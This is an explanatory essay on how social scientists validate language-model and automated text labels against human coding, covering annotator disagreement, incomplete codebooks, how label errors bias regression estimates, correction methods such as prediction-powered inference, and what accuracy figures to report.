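Social scientists who classify texts seldom have an expert who can settle the correct label, as a chemist often can for a chemistry question. They want to know whether a manifesto is populist or a speech appeals to morality, often in collections too large for anyone to read. They usually have a program label the whole collection, then label a sample by hand, which they call coding, and check how well the program's labels match their own.

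The habit of treating human coding as the standard dates from a time when programs mostly counted words. In a typical case from a university tutorial, *Validating automated content analyses*, a program calls a news article negative if it contains more negative words than positive ones. On 30 articles that a person had also labelled, the program found 8 of the 10 negative articles but wrongly flagged 6 others.

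A human reader was a sensible standard for such a program, but even a human can't directly observe a concept like populism. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that rules that leave no room for disagreement, such as counting a keyword, usually measure something other than the concept. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), perfect agreement on psychological concepts is unrealistic even among trained annotators. Item response scales can adjust for strict and lenient annotators, but they don't make the concept observable.

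### What researchers check

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed how researchers validate labels from language models. They screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. Sixteen papers (30 tasks) used human labels or survey answers as the standard. Five papers (6 tasks) gave no agreement figures for their standard, and some others reported only low or moderate agreement. For 8 tasks in six papers, the researchers reported no validation. Some human samples were very small, such as 50 posts out of 68,000.

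In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase but did not define it. One prompt, for example, asked only whether a post was offensive. Without a definition, it is hard to call a model's answer wrong.

Poor human labels can also lead researchers to misjudge a program. Song and colleagues simulated this for *In Validations We Trust?* (2020), comparing how well programs scored against human labels with how well they scored against the true labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion was substantially greater when nobody had ensured the quality of the human labels. According to the tutorial, Song and colleagues recommend labelling more than 1,300 documents, using more than one annotator and reaching a reliability of at least 0.7.

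With 1,300 documents, the sampling error in measured accuracy is only about one percentage point, but label errors can matter much more. Under the earlier formula, which assumes equally common classes and independent errors, a perfect program would score only about 92% against one annotator's labels at a kappa of 0.7.

An agreement threshold can also encourage bad practice. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) describe researchers who revise their procedures until agreement passes some arbitrary level, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them. The paper shows that this can severely bias later estimates. Using several annotators per document is not always best, either. Like Dorner and Hardt's work on ranking classifiers, *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021) finds that a fixed number of labels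 is more useful when spread over more documents.

### People and models with the same codebook

Nakamura and colleagues asked whether language models now apply a codebook as reliably as people do. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's original collection. Thirteen language models and the paper's three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, then labelled the texts independently.

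Everyone used the same codebooks, which the authors had drafted with a language model's help from the descriptions in the published articles. The authors did not practise together or discuss difficult texts, because that would have given them information the models lacked. Their agreement varied enormously:

| Concept | Krippendorff's alpha between the three people | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
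| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
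| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Some of the low alphas reflect rare classes. Fewer than 14% of the labels for Western dysfunction, for example, were positive. The three people agreed on emotive rhetoric no more than expected by chance.

In the top seven studies, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. In the bottom seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

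To see which texts caused the disagreement, Nakamura and colleagues held out one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the top seven studies, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they split. In the bottom seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. If all texts were equally hard and everyone erred independently, a split between two people would not help predict how a third person and a model would answer. The drop suggests that many of the same texts are difficult for both people and models.

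The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from a single study. Ten were the texts on which the models agreed most, and ten were those on which they agreed least. For the studies of climate security and fiscal policy, five political scientists who specialise in those topics labelled the same texts. The table shows how often two labels matched in those two studies:

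| Labels compared | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the authors | 93% | 60% |
| An author and a model | 96% | 58% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| An author and a crowd worker | 66% | 51% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists' agreement fell as far as the authors' did, even though the specialists had no part in choosing the texts. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is very low. The crowd workers agreed with the authors much less than the models did, even on the easy texts.

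Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement. For the concept of an adversary's domestic politics, the authors wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabelled the same texts, alpha between them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the authors, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The authors' agreement may have risen partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but that can't explain the models' improvement, since the models were given only the codebook.

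The reconstructed codebooks were a weakness of the main study, so the authors repeated the comparison on three other studies whose detailed codebooks were available. When judging whether a sentence was nostalgic, the original annotators had an average alpha of 0.56 with one another. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3-27B had alphas of 0.54 and 0.57 with those annotators. Weaker models sometimes did worse.

### Whether equal agreement means equal quality

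Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis" for preferring careful human annotators to capable models on label quality. It is not enough to show that models agree with annotators as often as annotators agree with each other. Suppose half of a set of speeches are hostile to immigrants, and two people each mislabel 10% of both kinds, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of the speeches. A model that also mislabels 10% of the speeches, but whose errors are all hostile speeches labeled as not hostile, would agree with each person on 82% too. The share of hostile speeches would be 50% according to the people's labels, which is correct, but 40% according to the model's.

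Models make such one-sided errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks. Some models avoided harmful labels and others overused them. On judgments of political stance, all the tested models shifted strong positions towards neutral.

People and models can also make the same mistakes, for instance on misleading items like those described earlier, and checking the items where they disagree won't reveal these mistakes.

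The human benchmark was also fairly low, so matching it is a modest achievement. The authors acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and that their study doesn't compare models with trained experts. If classes were equally common and errors were independent, a perfect model's average alpha with the three people would have been about 0.78 in the top seven studies and 0.53 in the bottom seven. These figures are rough because several classes were rare, but nearly all the models fell well short of them.

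The results support the weaker conclusion that, when people disagree about how to label a text, a model's disagreement with one person's label is poor evidence that the model is wrong.

### An incomplete codebook or a misapplied one

Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, divide wrong labels into two kinds. A *conceptualization error* occurs when the codebook leaves out something that matters to the researchers, so even an annotator who follows it perfectly gives some wrong labels. A *scoring error* occurs when the codebook is clear but the annotator misapplies it.

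Their example is a political scientist who wants to know whether large, peaceful protests turn voters against a government. One news report describes angry young people smashing shop windows, which the researcher would not want to count. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, an annotator may reasonably label the report as a protest, and the mistake is a conceptualization error. If the codebook excludes violence by participants and the annotator still labels the report as a protest, the mistake is a scoring error.

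Published codebooks differ on whether small or violent gatherings count as protests. ACLED, a widely used database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events where participants are violent. The codebook of the Automated Content Extraction program includes riots but requires "a large number" of people. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. The correct label for a report can therefore depend on which codebook suits the research question.

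Halterman and Keith argue that human annotators used to force researchers to define their categories, because annotators asked whether strikes count as protests or how many people make a protest. A language model given only the word "protest" will produce plausible labels without anyone having to answer such questions.

A codebook can also be incomplete because the team settled difficult points in conversation. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for sorting statements about European Union summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or plain description. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent annotators who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the original team's rules were probably never written down, and a model scored against the team's labels would lose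 points where the labels depend on those rules.

Tai and Li propose a way to find out what lies behind such mismatches. They run a model on a sample of labelled texts, find the classes it confuses most, and read five to ten texts for each kind of confusion. They then compare the written rules with the two labels:

| What the reviewer finds | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The rules clearly support the reference label | Model error |
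| The rules clearly support the model's answer, or similar texts have different reference labels | Reference-label problem |
| The rules are unclear, but clarifying them would settle the matter | Codebook defect |
| Only a new decision about the concept would settle it | Open question for the researchers |

They rewrite a rule only when the same defect appears in most of the texts they review, and test the new wording on texts they haven't used before. They tried this on the summit codebook and on one for political violence in Pakistan. Both times, the revisions reduced the errors they were aimed at, although some helped one model and not another. Because the test still used the original reference labels, it shows that the new wording better describes how the original annotators labelled texts, which may not be how the concept should be defined.

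### The case for an expert standard

Halterman and Keith recommend involving experts more. They suggest that two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly, and that the codebook is incomplete if they don't. They also think specialists should judge whether the codebook covers everything relevant to the concept, and that a language model can't replace their consensus. A model may recognise the word "protest", but it can't determine that violent events would spoil a particular study.

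Human labels also provide a standard that doesn't depend on the choice of model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading models rate the same work tasks for exposure to AI. The average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. In a later analysis of counties, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave an insignificant positive one. Without evidence from outside the models, a researcher has little basis for choosing between those results. Schroeder and colleagues found that labels from people who see a model's suggestions raise the models' scores, so such labels don't provide that evidence.

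The political-science chapter *AI and Research Methods* argues that human standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. Expertise doesn't remove all disagreement, as the specialists' 60% on difficult texts shows. Tai and Li's example suggests that a trained team's high agreement can come partly from conventions that outsiders can't see. Experts therefore seem most useful for defining the concept and finding gaps in the codebook. Their labels deserve much less trust on texts they disagree about than on clear ones.

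### How label errors shrink a regression coefficient

Social scientists often care less about individual labels than about how the labels relate to other variables. Suppose half of all parties are populist, and populist parties win 20% of the vote on average while others win 10%. A regression of vote share on a yes-or-no variable for populism gives a coefficient of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two averages.

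Suppose that 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, and that the errors are unrelated to the parties' vote shares. Of the parties labelled populist, 90% are populist, so their average vote share is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19%. The average for parties labelled non-populist is 11%. The coefficient falls from 10 points to 8 because each group now contains some members of the other.

If $\beta$ is the true coefficient, the measured one is on average

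$$\hat\beta = \beta\,(v_1 + v_0 - 1)$$

where $v_1$ is the share of "populist" labels that are correct and $v_0$ is the share of "non-populist" labels that are correct. The damage is greater when a class is rare. If only a tenth of parties were populist and the error rates stayed the same, half of the "populist" labels would be wrong. The coefficient would be 4.9 points, less than half its true value, although 90% of all labels would still be correct.

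Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, simulated this shrinkage and tested a correction that uses false positive and false negative rates. The correction removed most of the bias when the errors were unrelated to the outcome. They also examined published data on politicians' parties in 11 countries, where the models' error rates differed little and the correction worked well. They conclude that misclassification will rarely overturn a study's findings, but that researchers need a trusted sample to check whether it has.

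Bisbee and Spirling warn that the correction might fail or inflate the estimate when errors depend on the true class or the outcome. In a second dataset, of social-media posts, three versions of GPT mislabelled 14–15% of inoffensive posts and 34–42% of offensive ones.

Labelling errors related to the outcome can even create an apparent effect where none exists. For example, suppose 50 of 100 parties are populist, and populist and other parties do equally well: in each group, 25 parties win 20% of the vote and 25 win 10%. An annotator who associates populism with success mislabels five of the successful non-populist parties as populist and five of the unsuccessful populist parties as non-populist. The labels are still 90% correct, but the parties labelled populist now average 16% of the vote and the others 14%.

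### Correcting towards the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a model's labels for a whole collection with human labels for a random sample. To estimate the share of articles that report protests, it starts from the model's share and subtracts the model's average error in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model's label (1 for a protest, 0 otherwise), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of articles in the collection and $n$ is the number in the sample. If the model labels 30% of all articles as protests, and in the sample the model labels 30% as protests and people label 24%, the estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

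This is right if the human labels are right. But suppose the true share is 30% and the annotators missed a fifth of the protests. Then the model's uncorrected share was correct, and the correction made it worse. Labelling more articles with the same annotators would only narrow the confidence interval around 24%.

*Design-based supervised learning* applies similar reasoning to regressions and other analyses. It replaces each label with

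$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the model's output, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of selection for human labelling. If people label a tenth of the texts, each difference between a human label and a prediction counts ten times, to stand for the texts they didn't read. On average, $\tilde Y_i$ equals the human label, however bad the model is. The method therefore inherits whatever systematic errors the human labels contain.

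Halterman and Keith simulated the effect of an incomplete codebook. In their simulation, peaceful protests raised an outcome by 1 and violent events lowered it by 5. When the codebook explicitly excluded violent events, design-based supervised learning recovered the effect of peaceful protests without bias. When the codebook didn't mention violence, both the experts and the simulated model counted violent events as protests, which biased the estimate. A more accurate model made the estimate more precise, but the bias remained even when the model followed the codebook perfectly.

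Random human errors also bias results when researchers want to estimate the effect of the human-labelled variable. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies this with 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations of features such as whether an advertisement tells a story. A regression on noisy human ratings shrinks the coefficient to its true value multiplied by their reliability. If the reliability is 0.6 and the true coefficient is 10, correcting a model's labels to match the human ones leads to an estimate of 6, even with a larger validation sample. In the study, coefficients from uncorrected model labels were sometimes closer to the reliability-adjusted estimate than those from human labels, particularly for features on which people disagreed most. Such cases are hard to spot from standard validation figures.

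A second, independent rating can help. Suppose two people rate how strongly each advertisement tells a story, and their errors are unrelated to each other, to the true value and to sales. On average, those errors don't change the covariance between sales and the second rating or the covariance between the two ratings, so dividing the first covariance by the second gives the true coefficient. The paper develops an *instrumental-variable estimator* of this kind.

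Yes-or-no labels need more care because their errors depend on the true value. If a party is populist, an annotator can only err by labeling it "no". In the first example about parties, where the true coefficient is 10 and one annotator's labels give 8, simply dividing the covariances would give 12.5. The method also fails if the two annotators make the same errors.

Another approach is to have an expert correct some of the human labels. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary annotators label a random sample of texts and an expert review a random part of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their experiments, when the annotators' labels contained useful information, typical errors were 10–17% smaller than when only the expert's labels were used,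 and the confidence intervals remained reliable.

The expert can concentrate on texts where the annotators disagree, but must also review some where they agree, sampled with a known probability, to catch shared mistakes. The method treats the expert's label as correct by definition, so it can't correct the expert's own misunderstanding of the concept.

None of these corrections has a clear target if a text has no single correct label. For such cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 speeches clearly appeal to emotion, 500 clearly don't and 200 are ambiguous, the share that appeals to emotion is between 30% and 50%. To avoid reviewing every text, they use disagreement between models to estimate how many are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have reviewed. In its basic form, the method assumes that the labels on clear texts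 are right. A speech that everyone misreads in the same way would count as clear, so the true share could lie outside the range.

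## How to report accuracy against human labels

A classifier can get very different scores from the same annotators, depending on what its developers do with the labels. Suppose five annotators label 1,000 comments as abusive or acceptable. Each is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The classifier's true accuracy is 95%, though the team testing it doesn't know that. On average, the team would get these figures:

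| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Score against one annotator at a time | 77.0% |
| Score against the five-person vote | 89.8% |
| Usual 95% confidence interval for the vote score | 87.9% to 91.7% |
| Vote score corrected for independent label errors | 95.0% |
| Possible true accuracies without assuming independence | 84.0% to 95.6% |

The last two rows come from the correction and bounds derived earlier, using the vote's accuracy of 94.2%. The usual confidence interval, 1.9 points either way, allows only for variation in which 1,000 comments were sampled, and the true accuracy lies outside it. The range that allows for label errors, 84.0% to 95.6%, is three times as wide. Using 10,000 comments would shrink the confidence interval to 0.6 points either way but wouldn't narrow this range.

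### Estimating label accuracy

In practice the team has to estimate the 94.2%. The most direct way is for an expert to label a random sample of the comments without seeing the vote or the classifier's answer. If the expert confirms 188 of 200 voted labels, the estimate is 94%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses this kind of interval, with an adjustment for the size of the dataset.

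An error in the estimated label accuracy carries over to the corrected score. Here, the corrected score would be 99.7% if the labels were 90% correct and 92.3% if they were 97% correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines both sources of uncertainty. They study language models that mark answers right or wrong, but the algebra is the same for human reviewers. If the reviewer accepts a share $s$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the corrected accuracy has approximate variance

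$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{M(1-M)}{n} + \frac{A^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-A)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the checked sample. Adding test items reduces only the first term. If the reviewer can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, $s-f$ is small and every source of error grows.

A small check can leave a result undecided. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked 48 items for each of two conditions in a test of language models. After correction, the difference between the conditions could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger check would have narrowed this interval, but the correction would still have assumed that the checked items resembled those in the main test. Drawing the checked items at random from the main test avoids that assumption.

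A label model can estimate label accuracy from the annotators' agreement, without an expert. In the example, it would estimate the vote's accuracy to within about one percentage point, compared with more than three for the expert check. But, as shown earlier, it overestimates label accuracy when annotators share mistakes.

An expert can correct more errors in the same time by relabelling the comments the annotators disagreed on. In the example, the 256 comments with a three-to-two split contain about 51 of the 58 errors in the majority-vote labels. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in online shopping data labelled by language models. About 67% of the labels were wrong where the models' labels differed, compared with 2.4% where they matched. After an expert relabelled the items with differing labels, the labels' estimated accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.9%, with an interval of 96.7%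 to 99.0%. That interval assumes that the one expert was always right and that the unanimous labels contained no errors.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions of the corrections to choose which label to check next. Its method needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, while a comparison method needed 4,021. Any method that targets checks this way must give every item some chance of being checked and weight the results by those chances, or the estimate will be biased.

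### Scoring the classifier on the checked items

Scoring the classifier directly against the expert's 200 labels gives its accuracy to within about three points either way, and requires no assumption about shared errors as long as the expert is right. Using the same 200 labels only to correct the vote score gives a slightly wider interval, about 3.3 points either way, and still assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the vote's errors.

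Combining the two kinds of label does better than either:

$$\hat A = a + \lambda\,(M - M_s)$$

Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the checked comments according to the expert, $M_s$ is its score against the vote on those comments, and $M$ is its score against the vote on all 1,000. Suppose $a$ is 94.5%, $M_s$ is 88.5% and $M$ is 89.8%. Because $M_s$ is lower than $M$, the checked sample was probably a little harder than average, and the formula raises the estimate. The best weight $\lambda$ here is about 0.46, which gives an estimated accuracy of 95.1%, within about 2.5 points either way. This is a version of prediction-powered inference, which the last section used with a weight of 1.

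Each classifier needs its own comparison with the expert's labels. In an example from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a language model judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s-f$ was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen). Separate checks for each model, combined as in the formula above, restored the right order but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

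### Intervals over comments and annotators

The usual interval also treats the five annotators as fixed, although the team could have hired five others. Suppose their accuracies are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%. The classifier then scores between 68% and 86% against them, and its average is still 77%. To see how much this average depends on who did the labelling, a team can use a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from its own data:

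1. Draw 1,000 comments at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw five annotators in the same way, and keep all the labels each gave to the drawn comments.
3. Calculate the average score against these annotators.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling only the comments would give an interval of about 1.4 points either way. Resampling both the comments and the annotators widens it to nearly 6 points, and even that is too narrow, because five annotators are a small sample.

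This procedure doesn't suit scores measured against a vote. Drawing five annotators with repeats usually picks someone more than once, which makes the vote less accurate. With five equally good annotators, the redrawn votes would be right on 87% of comments instead of 94%, and the classifier's average score would drop from 89.8% to about 83%. A team that wants an interval for the vote needs a larger pool of annotators so that it can draw different panels of five.

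Pandita and colleagues match the resampling to how items are assigned to annotators. They resample items and annotators separately when every annotator labels every item, and resample whole batches first when each group labels its own batch. On the chatbot conversations described earlier, with 5,000 labels, a simulated difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the resampling did not account for who gave each label and 0.045 when it did. To compare two classifiers, a team should score both on the same comments in each resample.

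### What to publish

The following details would let a reader check the example:

| What to publish | In the example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, training, pay and codebook | Who the five people are and which rules they applied | Judge whose standard the classifier met |
| Labels per item and merging rule | Five, majority vote | Work out how much voting improved the labels |
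| Agreement, with an interval | 68% raw, 1.5 points either way | Estimate label accuracy |
| Scores against more than one target | 77.0% and 89.8% | See how far the result depends on merging |
| Scores by level of agreement | See the next table | Find where the mismatches are |
| Unmerged labels with annotator codes | 5,000 labels | Try another vote, label model or interval |

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting patterns of disagreement alongside agreement and its interval. It also suggests describing annotators' pay and time limits, because annotators in a hurry may take the same shortcuts and agree for the wrong reasons.

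*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compared a language model with the consensus of two annotators, then with one of the two chosen at random for each report. The model generally scored higher against the consensus, but the difference was modest for most findings. Scores against one annotator were less certain for rare or subjective findings, such as small strokes in the brain's outer layer. Which score to put first depends on whether the task has a correct answer, as discussed earlier.

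Results by level of agreement also need care. On average, the example would give:

| Split among annotators | Comments | Vote correct | Classifier's score against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 328 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Four to one | 416 | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| Three to two | 256 | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The classifier is 95% accurate in every row, so the whole drop in measured accuracy comes from errors in the vote. Readers might mistake this drop for evidence that the classifier struggles with contested comments. Real classifiers probably do make more mistakes on those comments, so a team needs expert labels from each row to tell the classifier's errors from the vote's.

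### Guidance and practice

Few papers report this much. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 language-processing conference papers in which people had judged long generated texts. They looked for 20 details and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven.

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
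| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Quality-control procedures | 22% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

None had calculated in advance how many items its comparison needed. Mei and colleagues offer a one-paragraph template, filled in with their own study, to show that the main details take little space. But the template gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while the body of their paper gives 81%.

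Mei and colleagues' survey covers judgments of generated text, but reporting has similar gaps across labelling tasks in general. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers described recruitment for 90% of tasks, but training for only 19%, and released the guidelines for 34%. About 60% of tasks had no agreement statistic, though some of those had only one annotator. After the conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, overall reporting kept improving, but more slowly than before, and the share of tasks with a stated number of labels per item fell from 69% to 63%. Papers also gave less detail when people were evaluating a model than when they were building a dataset. The study selected papers by keywords related to annotation, so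 reporting rates across all papers may be lower.

Reviews of other kinds of work found similar gaps in reporting. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In education research, *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that analysed students' comments on teaching. Nearly all the studies described their data, but only 57% described the annotation procedure and 13% reported agreement between annotators.

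A team can use expert labels to estimate the accuracy of its crowdsourced labels, but it needs expert-labelled items that it did not use to select annotators. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that crowdsourced hate-speech datasets mostly have about three labels per item, merged by majority vote, and that some teams use a small expert-labelled subset to exclude poor annotators. The remaining annotators would look more accurate on that subset than on other items, because the team kept them for doing well on it.

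*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), written for social scientists, recommends setting aside expert-labelled texts and deciding before the test how much agreement with them would be good enough. This stops a team from lowering its standard after seeing the results. The guide also recommends balancing the categories in the set-aside texts, which gives more information about rare classes but changes the measured accuracy. A classifier that is right on 70% of abusive comments and 98% of acceptable ones scores 84% on a balanced set. If a tenth of real comments are abusive, its accuracy in use is about 95%, so the team has to reweight the result to match the real proportions.

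Fang and colleagues also advise against expecting a model to match the labels nearly perfectly when people agree only moderately. That is sensible as a warning about low scores, but as shown earlier, agreement between people isn't a ceiling on a model's score.

### The case against longer reports

The strongest practical objection is cost. Five labels per comment cost five times as much as one, and the expert's time is extra. A team that only wants to rank classifiers can mostly use single labels, as Dorner and Hardt recommend. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found more stable results with one rating per item than with two ratings on half as many items. Documentation takes time too, and Mei and colleagues accept that teams working on fast-changing models may put speed first. But describing recruitment and the merging rule takes a few sentences,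 and a team that has already collected five labels per comment saves little by discarding them.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold some details about annotators. As a model of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce a dataset description that gives the nationalities, ethnicities, ages and genders of a team of 14, several of whom were the only member of their ethnic group. If the dataset also linked every label to its annotator's background, a colleague might work out who had called which comment abusive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need. Random annotator codes are enough for the bootstrap and most label models, and a team can publish broad group totals separately. The codes don't guarantee anonymity in a small team, so annotators should know before they start what the team will publish.

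A team can still give managers and leaderboards one headline number if it names the reference labels and puts the main uncertainty beside it. For the example, the team could write: "The classifier matched a majority vote of five trained annotators on 89.8% of 1,000 comments, and individual annotators on 77.0%. An expert who labelled a random sample of 200 of the comments agreed with 94% of the majority votes and 94.5% of the classifier's answers. Together, these results put the classifier's accuracy at about 95%, within 2.5 points either way if the expert is right."
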